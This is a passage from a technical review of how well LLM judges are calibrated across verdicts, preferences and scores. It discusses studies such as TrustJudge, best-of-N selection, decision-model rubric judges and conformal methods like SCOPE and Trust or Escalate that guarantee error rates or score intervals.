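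The ECE may not measure what the researchers trained the judges to do. If they had computed the Brier score on the ten votes per pair, it would exceed the squared error by the same amount for every method, because the extra term depends only on the votes. But on Gemma, the difference ranges from 0.018 to 0.039. So the researchers probably used the majority's choice as the label for the calibration figures, and a judge that reports the true vote shares can look underconfident against that label. Squared error better measures how well the judges learned the spread of votes.

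The training also reduced position bias, partly because the data included each pair in both orders. Before training, Qwen's verbalized confidence favored the same answer in both orders on only 50% of pairs. After training with the Brier reward, it did so on 90%. With temperature scaling, which never changes the preferred answer, token probabilities favored the same answer on 65% of pairs, about the same as without scaling.

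Li and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, it is better to collect one vote on each of many pairs than ten votes on each of fewer pairs. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the two groups of models also had different training methods. They suggest that the logarithmic reward did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. It may not do worse on other tasks. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained models to forecast real events and found that the logarithmic reward gave the lowest calibration error, while the Brier reward gave the best Brier score.

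Calibration on preferences, as on verdicts, depends on the mix of test items. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a calibrated judge may therefore lose its calibration when a developer chooses which pairs it compares.

Li and colleagues ran one test on human labels, using about 1,000 pairs from the PandaLM dataset. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority of three annotators on 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that training on simulated votes can improve a judge's agreement with human votes. The test didn't measure whether the judge's probabilities were calibrated, because it reduced each probability to a choice and the three votes to a majority.

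## Experiments that use one judge or method in several formats

Most of the experiments described so far tested one format at a time, so a difference between a study of verdicts and a study of scores may come from the judges, the data or the labels. Other researchers have asked the same judge about the same answers in two formats, or applied one method to several kinds of judgement. These studies come closest to showing whether calibration in one format carries over to another, although most of them measure consistency or accuracy instead.

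### Scores that contradict the judge's own choices

In *TrustJudge*, the judge and the answers stay the same and only the question changes. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 and also compares the answers in pairs. A pair counts as a conflict if the answer with the higher score doesn't win the comparison, or if the scores are equal but the comparison has a winner. The researchers tested about 10,800 pairs of answers with the ordinary method and with a new one:

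| Judge | Conflicts, ordinary method | Conflicts, new method | Correct choices, ordinary method | Correct choices, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

Many conflicts involve ties. If a judge gives two answers a 4 each but prefers one when comparing them directly, the pair counts as a conflict, although both scores may be right. Comparisons also produce ties, because the usual method presents the answers in both orders and records a tie when the two verdicts differ. A judge with a strong position bias therefore produces many ties, and each one counts as a conflict if the answers' scores differ. The conflict rate thus reflects coarse scales and position bias as well as real contradictions.

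The new method works on probabilities in both formats. For scores, the judge rates on a 100-point scale and the method takes the mean of its distribution. For comparisons, the method adds up each outcome's probability over the two orders and picks the largest sum. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

| Order | A better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
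| B first | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The ordinary method would record a tie because the winner changes with the order, but the new method picks A. For Llama 70B, taking the mean score lowered the conflict rate from 23.3% to 17.1%. With the finer scale added as well, the rate was 17.9%. The further drop to 14.9% presumably came from the new way of comparing.

Scores can conflict less often without being better calibrated. On the five-point scale, the new scores matched the reference better than the raw ones in only 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. Shifting every score by the same amount also leaves the conflict rate unchanged, since the rate depends only on which score is higher. The published formula for returning to the five-point scale introduces such an offset. It multiplies the score by the ratio of the two ranges (4/99 for a scale from 1 to 100)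 without adding a constant, so a score of 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5, and every other score is also almost a point too low.

Calibrated scores don't determine preferences, so some conflicts are not errors. The conflict rate also depends heavily on the question the judge is asked. When judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, Llama 70B's average conflict rate was 52.2% with the ordinary method and 41.5% with the new one.

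### Good scores but poor selections

Developers often use best-of-N selection, in which a judge picks which of several answers to a prompt to keep. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether scores that look valid overall are good enough for this. For each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 scored four answers from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with a stored reference score for each answer.

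Over all answers, the correlation was 0.47. Within prompts it was only 0.27. The judge picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, when guessing among four would succeed about 25% of the time. Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks)

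GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others, and the judge's scores reflect this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. But these differences don't help with choosing between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the answers to one prompt have reference scores of 95 and 85 and the judge gives both a 90, while the answers to another prompt have reference scores of 45 and 35 and the judge gives both a 40. The judge's scores are perfectly calibrated, since the answers it gives a 90 have an average reference score of 90, and those it gives a 40 have an average of 40. The overall correlation is 0.98. Yet the judge can't choose between the answers to either prompt, so its recovery is zero.

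Landesberg also shows that recovery should equal ρ, the correlation between quality and scores within a prompt, if both follow normal distributions and there are no ties. An answer whose score is one standard deviation above average is then expected to be ρ standard deviations better than average, so picking the highest score gains ρ times as much as picking the best answer. Expected recovery here would be 27%. Actual recovery was lower, probably in part because of ties, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs.

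Recalibrating five judges with isotonic regression on a shared sample of 500 prompts raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 percentage points). This was expected, since isotonic regression can't reorder answers. A correction that also used the answer's length could reorder them. It raised recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but among pairs with different scores it lowered agreement with the reference by 3.7 points.

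The mix of answers also affects these measures. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

Next, Landesberg kept the judge and the answers and changed the format. GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, and Landesberg set the results against its separate scores for the same pairs:

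| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties counting half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The judge could often tell which of two items was better even when it had scored them equally. It gave equal scores in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the items in these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of comparisons, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

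A smaller test had the opposite result, so neither format is reliably better for selection. The judge had to pick the best of four answers, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with scoring to 12.3% with pairwise comparison on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40 prompts. GPT-5's recovery with scoring was only 21% in the main experiment, so the two settings must differ in some important way.

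### Asking for a probability

None of these selection results tests whether a preference probability is calibrated. Landesberg did so on 490 pairs, comparing two sources of the probability that A is better. One was the judge's written answer to a direct question about that probability. The other was the token probabilities of "A" and "B" when the judge had to choose. The table groups the pairs by reported probability and shows how often A was in fact better:

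| Range | Written: average | Written: A better | Token: average | Token: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean error over the five ranges was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This mean weights every range equally, whereas ECE weights each range by the number of pairs in it. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ECE would probably be above 0.27. The ECE for written probabilities could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.23.

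Written probabilities were therefore better calibrated, as verbalized confidence was in most of the experiments on verdicts, but they were far from reliable. A was actually the better option less often when the judge gave it a probability of about 0.69 than when it gave about 0.43. The two methods used different prompts, and wording alone can change which method looks better.

In another test, the judge gave a 95% interval around each score. Only 74% of the intervals contained the reference score, so they were too narrow. Their width still had a correlation of 0.26 with how much a prompt would gain from a better choice of answer, compared with 0.01 for the top answer's lead in the judge's scores. Interval width can therefore help a developer decide which prompts need a second look, even when the intervals are badly calibrated.

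### From yes-or-no criteria to ordered levels

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used the same judges on two kinds of criteria in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Their main subject is Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe. A decision model returns a probability for every permitted answer and writes no text. They also tested another decision model (Perplexity's Decider) and three ordinary LLM judges.

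The judges assessed 5,003 pairs, each with an answer and a criterion. The pairs came from nine panels, or sets of items that people had already judged. Two panels had only yes-or-no criteria, and seven had mostly ordered levels. Every judge read the same criterion texts. Only the decision models reported probabilities, so the results on confidence don't cover the LLM judges.

On the yes-or-no panels, Jev's probability that an answer met the criterion had an ECE between 0.056 and 0.096. The Decider's ECE was 0.084 on chemistry answers and 0.148 on chatbot replies about health.

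Rao and Callison-Burch measured only discrimination on the ordinal panels, not calibration error. Jev's AUROC was 0.57 to 0.70 on six panels and 0.49 on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. The Decider's was 0.60 to 0.78 on the same six panels and 0.52 on ELLIPSE. Jev's AUROC was higher on the yes-or-no panels, at 0.80 to 0.86, but those figures aren't comparable because they measure how well the probability separates answers that meet a criterion from those that don't.

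The confidence number on the ordinal panels is not a probability either. With K options, including "cannot assess", it is approximately

confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

where p is the probability of the most likely option. On a five-level scale, K is 6 and a probability of 0.60 becomes a confidence of 0.52. Someone who compared that 0.52 with accuracy would find a perfectly calibrated judge underconfident.

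The formula also works in reverse, which allows a rough calibration check that the paper doesn't make. A confidence of 0.75 or more on a five-level scale means that Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.79. The paper reports how often such answers were right:

| Panel | Jev's probability, at least | Share right | AUROC, all confidence levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learner essays) | 0.79 | 13% | 0.49 |
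| HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) | 0.79 | 59% | 0.64 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 0.81 | 59% | 0.57 |
| FED-Turn (single turns) | 0.81 | 77% | 0.70 |
| USR-TC (dialogue replies) | 0.81 | 80% | 0.64 |
| USR-PC (dialogue replies) | 0.81 | 81% | 0.63 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 87% | 0.70 |

On the first three panels, Jev was overconfident by at least 20 percentage points where its confidence was highest. On HelpSteer2, its confidence still ranked errors about as well as on the USR panels. A developer could use that confidence to choose which ratings to review, but not to estimate how many of the remaining ratings are wrong. On the last four panels, the check can't rule out good calibration. It also can't rule out moderate overconfidence, because it uses the lowest possible probabilities.

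Part of the problem on ELLIPSE is that Jev and the LLM judges rate too low. They put at most 4.2% of pairs at levels 4 and 5, while the labels, which are the raters' average scores rounded to whole levels, put 36.3% there. Rounding exaggerates the gap, because nearly half of the averages fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. On all five of the individual criteria where Jev's confidence was worst at ranking errors, its ratings were too low on average. Strictness can cause this problem because a consistently strict judge can give high confidence to a rating that is one level too low.

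Before running the ordinal panels, Rao and Callison-Burch wrote down 13 expectations based on the yes-or-no panels. Two held, three held in a narrower form, three failed and one was reversed. One remained undecided, and the ordinal panels couldn't test the other three. These are the ones most relevant to calibration:

| Expectation about Jev | Result on ordinal panels |
|---|---|
| Its confidence predicts which verdicts are wrong | Held on six of seven panels, but failed on some criteria |
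| It is too lenient | Reversed, with ratings too low on six of seven panels |
| The way of asking doesn't change its verdicts | Failed, with accuracy changing by up to 10.5 points |
| No LLM judge is significantly more accurate | Failed on four panels |
| LLM judges repeat its most confident errors | Held for 242 of 252 verdicts |

The last result is a reason not to use agreement between judges as a substitute for labels. If the judges' errors had been independent after accounting for their general tendencies, about half of the 252 verdicts would have repeated Jev's error.

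The study can't show that the change of scale caused the failures, because the ordinal panels also had different subjects, raters, answer options and instructions. In one panel, the direction of Jev's error changed with the criterion while the format stayed the same, which is evidence against that explanation. On the same USR-TC replies, Jev was too lenient on one yes-or-no criterion, marking 90% of replies understandable when raters accepted 68%, and too strict on another, finding that 38% used the supplied fact when raters found 58%.

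A cleaner comparison keeps the ordinal items and the model the same and changes only how the model reports its rating. Jev either chose a level or returned its expected level, which the researchers rounded. For Jev, the expected level was significantly more accurate on four panels and never significantly less accurate. For the Decider, it was better on two panels and worse on two, so a developer can't assume that a reporting method that works well for one model will work well for another.

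### Fewer levels and the size of a gap

Changing the number of levels after the fact is riskier than asking the judge again. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, had six judges evaluate how AI systems call software tools. A judge gives each of four aspects, such as the choice of tools, a verdict of 0, 0.5 or 1. A program compares the same tool calls with a verified solution and calculates a reference value between 0 and 1. Agreement on each aspect is

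1 − |reference value − verdict|

Middle verdicts get substantial credit under this measure, since a judge that always answered 0.5 would score at least 50%. Without access to the solution, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% on hard queries.

Verma and colleagues also convert the three levels to two, with a remapping that counts every middle verdict as correct. This can raise agreement without any change in the judge. Suppose the reference value is always 0 or 1, and a judge gives 60 matching verdicts, 20 opposite ones and 20 middle ones. Agreement is 70% on the three-level scale, where middle verdicts get half credit, and 80% after the remapping. Testing the two-level format would require a prompt with only two options, because the three-level verdicts don't show how the judge would have resolved the middle cases. The verdicts also have no confidence attached, so neither figure measures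 calibration in the sense of matching confidence to accuracy.

Judges may agree about which of two outputs is better, but their scores may still not be interchangeable. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studies a language model that makes decompiled code (source code reconstructed from a finished program) easier to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the raw code an average of 1.46 out of 5 for usefulness and the improved code 4.89, a gap of 3.43 points out of a possible 4. When judges were compared on 20 pairs, they agreed on the order but not on the size of the gap.

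Preferences would hide that disagreement, because a judge that scores the improved code one point higher and a judge that scores it three points higher would both choose it. The example has only twenty pairs, and the difference in readability was obvious, so it doesn't show that judges would also agree on the order of two similar outputs.

### One method for all three formats

The best evidence for using one method across formats comes from *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026), which combines the judgements of 11 or 20 small models. Shin and Sala applied the same procedure to six datasets with scores and six with yes-or-no labels or preferences.

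To find superficial features that sway the judges, the method changes the formatting, length or position of an answer while trying to keep its quality the same, and records how each judge's score moves. It then weakens the parts of the scores that change with these features. Suppose longer wording raises the first judge's scores by 1 and doesn't affect the second judge's. At half strength, the method would halve the first judge's scores and leave the second's unchanged, turning scores of 4 and 3 into 2 and 3. Finally, it averages the scores, using weights that preserve differences between items but penalize sensitivity to the superficial changes.

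Shin and Sala compared the method with majority voting, simple averages and more elaborate ways of combining judges. Their method had the lowest average absolute error on all six score datasets. The largest improvement was on Yelp reviews, where the error fell from 0.694 with the best alternative to 0.508. The method also had the highest accuracy on five of the other six datasets. On RewardBench 2, for example, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 65.8%. The exception was a set of online comments, where an earlier method was 74.7% accurate and the new one 73.9%.

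Shin and Sala call this procedure calibration, but they use the word in a fourth sense, for reducing the influence of superficial features. Their success on verdicts and preferences is evidence only of accuracy, because fixed thresholds turned the judges' numerical scores into labels or choices before the researchers checked them. The absolute errors on the score datasets are more relevant, since they measure how close the combined scores are to the human scale. But they don't show whether the method can predict the spread of ratings or identify which of its scores are likely to be wrong.

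Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, come closer to testing one method of producing calibrated predictions across formats. They used human labels to convert the outputs of up to seven judges into a prediction, and scored it by squared error, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. The four datasets included ratings of summaries and preferences between chatbots' answers.

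The researchers compared simple methods, such as weighted averages followed by isotonic regression, with a table with a separate entry for every combination of judge outputs. The table can capture any interaction between judges, but seven yes-or-no judges produce 128 combinations, and seven judges on a five-point scale produce 78,125. Most entries then have few labels or none. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a specific pattern across six judges, and its error on that data fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew.

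These results support using one procedure for several formats if the developer refits it for each dataset. Neither paper reports fitting a correction on one format and applying it to another. Such a correction might transfer poorly, since the values Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted for their vote-count model on translations generally worked poorly on chatbot answers, even though both tasks used pairwise preferences.

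## Experiments on guaranteed error rates and score intervals

The corrections described so far can improve a judge's numbers, but they do not guarantee an error rate on new items. Conformal prediction does, under certain conditions. It uses a labelled sample to set a threshold or margin that keeps the error rate on new items below a limit the user chooses, without changing the judge's confidence.

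Suppose a judge predicts human ratings, and its predictions for nine labelled answers are off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 points. If these nine answers and a new one come from the same source in random order, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new error exceeds 1.2 is one in ten. If the judge predicts 3.5 for the new answer, the interval from 2.3 to 4.7 contains the human rating with 90% probability. In general, with n labelled items and an allowed miss rate α, the margin on each side of the prediction is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labels and α = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest.

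The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled and new items is equally likely. This is true for a random split of one dataset, but not when the labelled questions are easy and the new ones are hard. The argument still holds if the judge is inaccurate or overconfident, because larger errors produce a wider interval.

For a verdict or a preference, an interval that includes both options rules nothing out, so researchers let the judge abstain when it is unsure and limit the share of errors among the judgements they accept. A person or a stronger judge can then decide the remaining cases.

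### How SCOPE accepts a preference

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply this idea to pairwise preferences:

1. Ask the judge in both orders and average its token probabilities for A. In the earlier example, 0.90 and 0.40 gave p = 0.65, so the judge's choice is A.
2. Compute the entropy, −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is 0.647 here. Its maximum is 0.693, at p = 0.5, and it falls to 0.199 at p = 0.95.
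3. Accept the choice if the entropy is at or below a threshold, and abstain otherwise.

If a judge's preference changes with the order of the answers, its probability p ends up near 0.5 and it abstains. The entropy adds no information beyond p, because it always falls as p moves away from 0.5. An entropy threshold of 0.647 therefore accepts the same pairs as requiring a probability of at least 0.65 for the preferred answer.

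The labelled sample determines the threshold. If m labelled pairs fall under a candidate threshold and the judge is wrong on k of them, the threshold passes when

k − α·m ≤ −1, or equivalently m ≥ (k + 1)/α

With an error target of 10%, k errors therefore require at least 10(k + 1) accepted pairs. Here is an invented example:

| Entropy threshold | Accepted pairs | Errors | Accepted pairs needed | Passes |
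|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60 | 2 | 30 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 110 | 10 | 110 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 150 | 15 | 160 | No |
| 0.60 | 210 | 19 | 200 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 300 | 45 | 460 | No |

SCOPE uses the largest threshold that passes, 0.60, even though a stricter one failed. The extra 1 in the formula is a safety margin for the new pair, and it matters less as the sample grows. A threshold with no errors needs ten accepted pairs to pass, while one with 49 errors needs 500, an observed error rate of 9.8%.

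### What SCOPE achieved

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, using half as the labelled sample. These are averages over 1,000 random splits with a 10% target. The ECE is for all pairs, before any abstention:

| Judge | MT-Bench: ECE | Accepted | Errors | RewardBench: ECE | Accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.143 | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.104 | 59.4% | 9.9% |
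| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.174 | 50.4% | 9.8% | 0.103 | 89.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.172 | 50.2% | 9.9% | 0.071 | 98.3% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.145 | 54.3% | 9.8% | 0.062 | 93.5% | 9.9% |

On Chatbot Arena, the ECE was between 0.112 and 0.169, the judges accepted 43% to 58% of pairs, and the error rate was again just under 10%. Without abstention, the same judges were wrong on 22% to 27% of MT-Bench pairs when shown each pair in only one order. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, the 7B judge accepted only 2.3% of pairs and the 14B judge 11.4%.

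The number of accepted pairs depends on discrimination rather than calibration. On MT-Bench, the 14B judge had a higher ECE than the 7B judge but accepted twice as many pairs, because its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.685 for the 7B judge. Verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than the averaged probability in 7 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, but its AUROC was never above 0.502, so it would have been useless for choosing which pairs to accept.

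The guarantee also does not calibrate the judge's confidence. If the 32B judge was overconfident at every confidence level on MT-Bench, its accuracy of 78% and ECE of 0.172 imply an average confidence of about 96%. The accepted half of its choices had the highest confidence, so their average was at least that high, but only 90% of them were right.

The researchers removed all ties before the experiment. In practice, a judge will also see pairs that readers would call tied, and its choice on such a pair is neither right nor wrong under this rule. The 10% limit covers only pairs on which people have a preference, and a developer can't identify those in advance.

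### Trust or Escalate and a stronger guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes an earlier method that starts with a cheap judge and passes a pair of responses to a stronger one only if the first judge's confidence is too low. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

The "simulated annotators" method measures confidence by averaging the judge's probabilities over five prompts, each showing five examples of one human annotator's preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.095. Examples with random labels lowered it to 0.113, so most of the gain didn't depend on real preferences.

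SCOPE's guarantee is also different, because it aims to keep the error rate below the target on average over possible labelled samples. A developer with an unlucky sample may therefore exceed the target. With Skywork-Critic, a model fine-tuned for judging, SCOPE's error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so many individual splits were above 10%. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test pairs. Jung and colleagues instead choose a probability δ and require the true error rate to stay below the target for at least 1 − δ of labelled samples, or 90% when δ is 0.1.

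To do this, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate from the binomial distribution. They begin with the strictest threshold and loosen it until the bound exceeds the target. This needs more evidence than SCOPE's rule, as these calculations for a 10% error target show:

| Errors in the labelled sample | Accepted pairs needed, SCOPE | Accepted pairs needed, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
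| 0 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 |
| 5 | 60 | 91 |
| 9 | 100 | 140 |

On TL;DR, a set of summaries, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accepted 55.7% of pairs at a 10% error target and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 splits. GPT-4 with a threshold picked from the observed error rate, without a confidence bound, accepted 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On Chatbot Arena, with a 15% target, the cascade accepted 63.2% of pairs, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions. Using five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Using one cost 0.66 times as much and still accepted 60.9% of pairs.

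Badshah and colleagues compared the two methods on MT-Bench at a 10% target:

| Method | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or Escalate | 22.6% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| SCOPE | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% |

This comparison exaggerates SCOPE's advantage. It ran Trust or Escalate with a single judge instead of the cascade, and measured the simulated annotators' confidence by counting votes, which allows only three values (0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), so the threshold could accept little more than the unanimous pairs. The original method averages probabilities, which gives much finer thresholds. Trust or Escalate also met a stricter requirement than SCOPE.

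### A gap in SCOPE's guarantee

SCOPE's theorem, that the error rate among accepted pairs is at most α for any exchangeable data, fails in a simple case. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its entropy is unrelated to its errors. Every threshold has a true error rate of 20%, so the only way to stay below 10% is to accept nothing. But there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the ten labelled pairs with the lowest entropy contain no errors. The rule is then satisfied, and the system accepts pairs, 20% of which are wrong. Averaging over labelled samples doesn't lower this error rate, because every accepted pair has a 20% chance of being wrong. Jung and colleagues' rule can fail in the same way, but for at most a share δ of labelled samples, which its guarantee allows.

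The proof treats the new pair as interchangeable with the labelled pairs, although only the labelled pairs determined the threshold. Conformal prediction methods usually justify this step with a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. SCOPE's loss can do both, as the invented example above shows. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proved that its standard procedure can miss the target by an arbitrary amount with such losses, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for them. SCOPE takes its rule from *LEC* (2025), which proposes it as a less conservative alternative to confidence bounds.

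The practical danger is smaller when there are many labels and the judge's confidence is informative. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show for a related procedure that the possible excess over the target shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it. SCOPE's main tests used 1,000 labels, and its average error rates were below 10%. Its rule therefore has good empirical support for similar judges, but a developer who needs a strict limit should use a confidence bound.

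Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that Trust or Escalate assumes a judge is less likely to disagree with people when its confidence is higher. In principle, testing thresholds in a fixed order remains valid without this assumption, but a chance cluster of confident errors can stop the test early and leave few accepted pairs.

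The assumption that higher confidence means higher agreement with people holds less well when the judge must pick the best of many answers. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often raising the confidence threshold failed to raise agreement, on a scale where 0 is perfect order and 0.5 is random. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty. They instead use conformal prediction to find a shortlist that contains people's favorite with probability 1 − α, then either pick from it with an error rate of at most ε or abstain. With α and ε both set to 10%, the final choice should be right at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the favorite more often on items the judge accepts than on those where it abstains.

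### Looking up the answer before abstaining

A judge giving right-or-wrong verdicts may be unsure because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) first ask the judge for a verdict from memory. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the system searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. A second threshold determines whether the system accepts the new verdict or abstains. The researchers choose both thresholds together, using the same kind of confidence bound as *Trust or Escalate*.

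With a 20% error target, web search raised the share of accepted verdicts from 7% to 82% when Qwen3-8B judged a same-size model's answers to one set of factual questions. But with a 5% target, no more than 21% of verdicts were accepted for any judge on any of the four datasets.

The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. Two details weaken the guarantee. In the main results, the labels came from another LLM, which compared each answer with a reference answer, so the limit applies to disagreement with that model. The proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues report a more conservative version that accounts for this search.

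### From token probabilities to a score interval

For ordinal scores, the guarantee concerns coverage, the share of intervals that contain the human rating. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine ways to build such intervals. All of them start from the judge's token probabilities for the possible ratings. One of the methods, conformalized quantile regression (CQR), works like this:

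1. On some of the labelled items, fit a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit for the human rating from the logarithms of these probabilities.
2. On other labelled items, measure how far each human rating y falls outside its limits, using max(lower − y, y − upper). The value is negative if the rating is inside.
3. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these values as the margin, and move both limits outwards by that amount.

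If the limits for a new answer are 2.6 and 4.1 and the margin is 0.3, the interval runs from 2.3 to 4.4. When people rate in whole numbers, only 3 and 4 fall inside it, so shrinking the interval to 3–4 excludes no possible rating. Expanding it to 2–5 raises coverage but makes it less informative. Sheng and colleagues adjust each limit to a possible rating. In some datasets, possible ratings are a third of a point apart because the labels are averages of three raters.

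These are the widths and coverage after adjustment for GPT-4o mini, with a 90% target. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so the greatest possible width is 4:

| Method | Summaries: consistency | Summaries: coherence | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2CCP | 0.68, 92.2% | 2.62, 92.8% | 2.09, 86.9% |
| CQR | 1.15, 95.5% | 2.87, 94.9% | 3.53, 95.7% |
| CHR | 0.70, 91.8% | 2.41, 87.8% | 1.94, 83.2% |
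| Ordinal APS | 2.28, 71.5% | 1.88, 64.8% | 0.58, 73.9% |

R2CCP, which estimates how likely the rating is to fall in each part of the scale, best balanced interval width and coverage. Ordinal APS, which is designed for ordered levels, did far worse. On fluency, its intervals contained only 13.7% of human ratings.

These shortfalls are surprising because random splits make the items exchangeable, so a valid conformal method should reach 90% coverage on average, however poor the judge and however few the labels. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets, with about 200 examples each, were too small. But before adjustment, CHR also covered only 83% on coherence, with 800 labels. The implementations probably departed from the theory, for example by using the same labels to fit the model and to set the margin. Developers should therefore check coverage on separate labels, even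 when a method's coverage guarantee has been proved.

The interval's midpoint can also serve as a corrected score. For fluency, using the midpoint reduced GPT-4o mini's average error from 1.98 points to 0.49.

### When the interval covers most of the scale

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied the same methods to judges that evaluate answers about images. On 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of task, R2CCP's intervals for LLaVA-Critic-7B had 90.0% coverage and an average width of 3.05. CQR's intervals had an average width of 3.95, and after adjustment they covered the whole scale from 1 to 5 for every answer, which guarantees that they contain the correct score but gives no information about it.

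Even an average width of 3.05 reflects little information from the judge. People gave only 11.2% of the answers a 1, so using an interval from 2 to 5 for every answer would give a width of 3 and a coverage of 88.8% without any judge. Widening the interval to the whole scale for a random ninth of the answers would raise coverage to 90% and the average width to 3.11. LLaVA-Critic's intervals are barely narrower than that, and those of Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B are slightly wider, at 3.13. Gemini 2.5 Flash does somewhat better, at 2.85.

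Gemini was also the most overconfident of the three. It gave its chosen score a probability above 0.99 on 83% of answers, compared with 26% for LLaVA-Critic. Its intervals could still be the narrowest because R2CCP uses the relative sizes of all five probabilities, including the tiny ones. Narrow intervals therefore aren't evidence that a judge's own confidence is calibrated.

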